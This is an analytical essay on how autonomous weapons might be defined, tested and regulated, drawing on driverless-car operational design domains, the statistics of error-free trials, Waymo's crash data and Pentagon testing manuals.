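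An army that only wants the target dead can make up for unreliable drones by sending more of them. If each drone has an 80% chance of success and failures are independent, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one of three succeeds, and it matters little to the army if the other two crash in a field.

A drone that "works 80% of the time" may miss or hit the wrong person the other 20%. Suppose 15% of drones hit nothing and 5% hit the wrong person. Sending three instead of one raises the chance of killing the target from 80% to 99.2%, but it also raises the chance of hitting at least one wrong person from 5% to 14%. If all three run the same software, they may make the same mistake, so sending more would help less than calculated here.

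Russell's comparison depends on how much error, and what kind, the user will tolerate. An assassin or an army indifferent to civilians can manage with crude software and almost no operational design domain. An army that intends to follow the law has to build a weapon that usually hits its target and very rarely hits anyone else, or use its weapons only where no one else is present. That may be harder than building a self-driving taxi, which can stop when it is unsure. Andriy Chulyk, the Ukrainian manufacturer, drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison, citing Tesla's long struggle with self-driving as a reason not to pursue full autonomy.

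Russell was discussing whether anyone could build such weapons, and he was right about that. He also considers the debate about accuracy a distraction. His main fear is that cheap, pilotless drones could kill millions of people, which wouldn't require great accuracy.

### Crootof on misleading analogies

People often explain autonomous weapons by comparing them with something familiar. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) begins with self-driving cars, chess programs and armed drones. Unlike a self-driving car, whose passenger sets the destination, a chess program selects which enemy pieces to capture.

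Crootof argues that such comparisons can settle a legal question before anyone has examined it. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, it is lawful as long as people can use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but if it is like a soldier, it must make that distinction itself, which in 2018 she thought none could do. She finds that campaigners on both sides switch between the two comparisons as it suits them. She also considers comparisons to child soldiers and animals, and concludes that every analogy either understates or exaggerates a weapon's independence.

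This criticism applies to the driving levels, which assign somebody the role of driver and so suggest who is responsible. It applies much less to the operational design domain. An army can specify a munition's time limit, area and target types without likening the munition to a car or adopting traffic law. The danger lies in the term's associations. Officials who have heard that a self-driving taxi is safe inside its domain may assume that a weapon inside its domain is lawful.

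Her other objection is that analogies restrict the imagination. One of her examples is the phrase "driverless car", which makes people picture an ordinary car with an empty driver's seat, even though the technology might become a network of vehicles on a smart highway. An autonomous weapon could likewise consist of scattered sensors, drones and a central computer, none of which would count as an autonomous weapon on its own.

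That objection does apply to domains, because J3016 assigns each domain to one feature of one vehicle. A sensor, the software that ranks targets and the drone that strikes them could each be working within their limits while together they attack something nobody had considered. Engineers would have to write a domain for the whole network as well as for its parts.

A related problem is that some weapons can change by learning during a mission. Crootof notes that legal reviews are based on the assumption that any important change will be discovered before soldiers use the altered weapon. An operational design domain depends on the same assumption because it describes the system as designed, and the system may be different after a week at the front. She suggests short deployments, regular resets or a ban on learning in the field, at least for selecting and attacking targets.

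Her own advice on testing comes close to defining an operational design domain. She recommends trying a weapon in many real and simulated settings, then clearing it only for sufficiently similar ones. She also thinks animals are in many ways the best comparison for autonomous weapons, because armies deal with their unpredictability by training them and limiting their use. In the Second World War, the Soviet army taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German ones ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs sought out Soviet tanks because they recognised the smell.

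## Can testing show that a weapon works within its domain?

A claim that a weapon is safe is testable only if it specifies where the weapon will fly, what it will attack and how often it may be wrong. A written domain supplies most of these details. Suppose a manufacturer claims that, over open farmland in clear daylight, its munition would attack fewer than one in 100 of the civilian vehicles it passes. Testers can fly the munition over a farm while tractors drive around below, and count how many it would attack.

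*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen 2021), a study for the US Navy, lists 565 questions about the risks of military autonomous systems. Each is worded so that officials can turn it into a contract requirement that testers can check. Some concern how well the tests represent the conditions of use, and others concern whether a mission will last so long, or cover so much ground, that an earlier risk assessment no longer holds.

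Testers also have to decide what to count as a trial and as an error. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which was 18% of their 11 engagements but a tiny share of their chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. For the hypothetical tank-hunting munition, a trial could be one encounter with a civilian look-alike, such as a tractor, and an error would be a decision to attack it.

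### How far a car has to drive

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher.

If R is the chance that a car completes any one mile without a fatal failure, its chance of completing n miles is R multiplied by itself n times. A car with the human fatality rate could complete a short test by luck. The test therefore has to be long enough that such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

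n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(R)

With R set to the human rate, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the fatality rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a human-level rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die in the process. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so just under four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before putting them on sale.

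### What 271 million driverless miles show

Ten years later, one company has almost covered the distance. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This does not complete the 2016 test, which requires that nobody die. Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It does compare more common outcomes:

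| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo takes the data for its own cars from the crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, regardless of who was at fault. It takes the data for human drivers from police records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported to police, but does not adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation.

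The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although late-night driving is riskier, and the cities involved get little snow. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo is being compared with actual traffic rather than with a careful driver. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveats that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

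Even so, this is strong evidence that a machine can be safer than people inside a stated domain. According to Waymo, its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. But the company collected this evidence by running a taxi service. Before each release, it had to rely on a "safety case", a structured argument supported by tests and simulations. To collect the same kind of evidence about a munition, an army would have to use it in attacks.

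### Three hundred trials for one per cent

The formula for cars also works for weapons. If a munition makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the error rate is below 10% therefore takes about 30 trials without an error, below 1% takes about 300, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

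A munition with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. A test that allows one error needs 473 trials to support the same limit, and a test that allows two needs 628. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to prefer longer tests that allow a few errors.

The number of trials needed grows quickly when a domain covers varied conditions. Suppose designers want the munition to hunt four types of target over five types of terrain, in three kinds of weather, by day and by night. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in each one separately would take 36,000 trials, or nearly five years at 20 a day. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about six of the 120 combinations would pass by chance.

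The Department of Defense accepts that it cannot test every possible interaction between an autonomous system and the world. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the number of these interactions as "unmanageably large".

### What pooling saves

Testers can save most of those trials by combining results from different conditions, but each saving depends on an assumption:

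| Test plan | Trials | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trials in every combination | 36,000 | None about how the combinations are related |
| 300 trials in each of 20 combinations that between them include every pair of conditions | 6,000 | No failure requires three or more conditions at once |
| 300 trials spread over all 120 combinations | 300 | The munition will meet the same mix of conditions in use |

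The 20-combination plan is a simple form of combinatorial testing, a method named in the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*. The plan would include fog with woodland, fog with darkness, and woodland with darkness, but perhaps never all three together.

The smallest test plan can miss a dangerous weakness. Suppose the munition is wrong one time in five when it hunts rocket launchers over woodland in fog at night, and never wrong otherwise. Its average error rate is only 0.17%. If testers ran three trials in that combination, they would have a 51% chance of seeing no error. A commander who then used the munition only in that combination would get an error rate of one in five, not 0.17%.

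Pooling also requires independent trials. Flying past the same tractor 300 times mostly shows that the software recognises that tractor. Testers need many tractors, farms and days, and material that the developers have not used for training. The Department of Defense therefore requires an independent set of test data that testers withhold from the developers.

The share of matches that are correct also depends on the mix of objects the weapon encounters. In the earlier farmland example, about 69% of the munition's matches were correct. In a test with equal numbers of tanks and look-alikes, 99% of the same software's matches would be correct. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to its performance in operations.

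Simulation can help testers choose which conditions to test in the field. The Department of Defense advises starting with large batches of cheap experiments on single components, such as a camera and its recognition software. Testers can then save expensive field tests for conditions where the result is uncertain, since a test with a predictable result adds little evidence. This finds faults efficiently, but results from deliberately difficult cases don't estimate how often the munition fails in ordinary use, so testers can't simply apply the 3/n rule to them.

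### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble the situations the weapon will meet, and an enemy who adapts can make that assumption false. Suppose a munition passes 300 trials without attacking a dummy tank, and the enemy then builds a new dummy that fools it every time. If one in four of the objects it meets is the new dummy, its error rate is at least 25%. The calculation from the 300 trials was correct for the old dummies, but even 3,000 trials against them would not have helped with the new one.

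Errors involving civilians are more predictable in one respect, because farmers do not modify their tractors to deceive a munition. Tests of how often the software mistakes an ordinary tractor for a tank can therefore give results that remain useful. The enemy can still affect that rate indirectly. If it disguises tanks as farm vehicles, the army using the munition may loosen the target profile to catch them, and the munition will then attack more real tractors.

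Testers can try to defeat the weapon themselves. The Department of Defense requires its live-fire tests of AI systems to include attempts to corrupt the data, evade recognition and extract information from the software. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the testers find none, they have no formula for calculating the probability that an enemy will also fail.

### Crashes that designers did not foresee

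Tests can also miss ordinary events that nobody thought to include. Cummings draws on an earlier analysis of crash reports that sorted California's driverless-car crashes in 2023 into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example | Did designers foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for nothing, and the driver behind runs into it | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | Another car knocks a pedestrian into a Cruise robotaxi's path | No |
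| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or gate | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car misjudges how a cyclist will move | Yes |

According to Cummings, 83% of the crashes belonged to categories that designers recognised only after the cars were on real roads. A collision from behind does not prove that the car in front braked for an imaginary obstacle, so these crashes are only possible cases of such braking. Cummings finds the 50% share worrying because, when humans drive, the driver behind causes only about 30% of crashes. But a share can be high simply because a car avoids most other kinds of crash.

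Waymo's newer data suggest that this is part of the explanation. Front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of the injury crashes involving its cars, yet the cars have 48% fewer such collisions per mile than human drivers do. The 48% figure includes any crashes in which the Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead.

The same data make it hard to accept Cummings's stronger statement that any claim that AI drives better than humans is false. Cummings's reason is that remote staff assist every driverless car. Waymo agrees that remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and the crash figures measure the whole service, including the staff. But staff who only advise the car can't explain how it reacts when a pedestrian steps into the road. Cummings's criticism of language models in weapons also relies on results from old systems such as GPT-4, which don't show how current ones perform.

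Cummings's argument about testing does not depend on those claims. A simulation contains only what its programmers put in it, and some failures appeared only when cars encountered real shadows, low sun and other drivers. She therefore wants governments to build physical ranges for testing military AI, and suggests that companies could share the cost. She adds that airlines and manufacturers solved automation problems in the 1990s partly by sharing accident reports, which driverless-car companies are reluctant to do.

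She prefers this to a ban, which she calls impractical because the AI in a weapon can be the same as the AI in a household device or an airliner's route planner. This is a good argument against banning the software but a less persuasive one against banning a use of it. The Mine Ban Treaty, for example, prohibits a type of weapon without prohibiting the sensors inside it. States could also ban some autonomous weapons and build test ranges for the rest.

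A test range can supply real dust, glare and tractors, but its staff still choose most of what happens there. Driverless cars encountered unexpected events among millions of people going about their day, which an army can't reproduce on a fenced site. Testers could add some unplanned events by inviting outsiders, such as local farmers, to drive their own vehicles through the area while the munition flies unarmed.

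### How many errors are acceptable?

Suppose an army decides that it will accept one false match in 200 missions, and that the munition searches one square kilometre a minute. The mission limits then determine how good the software has to be and how much testing would show it:

| Mission limits | Look-alikes per mission | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
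| 30 minutes, four look-alikes per square kilometre | 120 | 1 in 24,000 | 72,000 |
| Five minutes, same area | 20 | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Five minutes, 0.1 look-alikes per square kilometre | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

Tight limits therefore reduce the amount of evidence needed as well as the risk. At 20 trials a day, an army could finish the trials for one combination of conditions in 15 days in the last row, but would need almost ten years in the first. The 300 trials in the last row are enough only if the commander is right that there are few tractors in the area.

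An army cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether one false match in 200 missions is acceptable. Car regulators have an obvious benchmark in the human crash rate. An army could compare a munition with its own gunners and pilots, but it would need reliable records of how often they attack the wrong target in similar conditions. Even a munition with a lower error rate than theirs could cause more total harm if it were cheap enough to use far more often.

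In the United States, the officials who oversee these standards and judge the test results work for the Department of Defense, the organisation that wants to use the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The operational test director then judges whether a weapon has done well enough in realistic tests.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a more open process. They start with a matrix that combines the likelihood and severity of harm to rate the risk as negligible, low, high or extreme. They then adjust the rating for the strength of the evidence, so that an unlikely event can get the same rating as a more likely one if little is known about it. This adjustment is sensible because a munition with 30 error-free trials and one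 with 3,000 both have an observed error rate of zero, but 30 such trials are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

The paper's sample matrix is only an illustration and is too coarse to use directly. It divides likelihood into bands of 20 percentage points and rates the risk of serious harm in the lowest band as negligible. A weapon with a 19% chance of causing serious harm would therefore get the same rating as one with a 0.1% chance. The paper also discusses finer versions with continuous scales.

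Blanchard and colleagues think the threshold should also depend on how much risk the affected community will accept, weighed against the military benefit. They want an international forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide this. They concede that a community is hard to define for a worldwide rule. They set no figures because states have not agreed on any and the numbers could look arbitrary.

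That caution is understandable, but a test can't have a pass mark until somebody chooses a number. If no forum chooses one, defence ministries will. A ministry could at least put its threshold in writing before the trials begin, so that it can't later pick one the weapon already meets.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of the software. If engineers retrain a munition to recognise tanks covered in tyres, they may also unintentionally change how it treats a farm trailer loaded with tyres. The old trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

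Waymo has the same problem, since its 271 million miles combine many software releases. It argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few in each group for reliable comparisons, and it evaluates each new release separately before use. The published crash rates are therefore averages across similar releases, and the newest may be better or worse than the average.

After a change, the Department of Defense requires appropriate new tests to check that critical safety features still work, preferably using automated tools such as simulation where feasible. A large enough change can also require a new senior review. But the department also wants testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. These aims conflict because a quick update leaves little time for 300 field trials, let alone 36,000.

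Recorded images can ease the conflict, because a computer can run an updated classifier on thousands of old images of tractors much faster than a crew can fly past real ones. This checks recognition but not navigation, fuzes or how the parts work together. Developers who repeatedly fix the errors the test reveals may also fit the software to those images. The Department of Defense wants its independent test set to grow over time, which helps if the new images show places and vehicles that the developers haven't seen.

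An unchanged weapon can also need retesting because the conditions it encounters may change. Engineers call this "data drift" when the change is gradual, for example when an army replaces its tanks or snow covers the fields. The Department of Defense tells programme managers to set criteria for new tests after a weapon enters service. It also tells testers to support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version still suits the conditions.

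### The state of American testing

Testing takes trained staff, and Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the US government had significantly reduced its workforce for testing and evaluating AI. She gave no figures for the cuts.

The Pentagon has continued to issue instructions, publishing its guidebook on testing autonomous systems in September 2025 under an acting director. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in March 2026 it also released a manual on cyber testing during development. New manuals can help a small staff work more effectively, but they also add to its workload.

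The 2024 manual on operational testing mainly covers supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples such as pictures of tanks. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI until the department has more mature procedures for testing them. A munition that used reinforcement learning to plan its search would therefore fall partly outside the manual, although the directive's general requirement for realistic testing would still apply.

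Cummings wants the UN, NATO and interested countries to make up for the American cuts by agreeing on detailed test protocols and giving one another access to test ranges. Countries that did this would learn about failures they had not found themselves. They would also have to reveal some of their own weapons' failures, and she notes that armed forces are seldom open about those.
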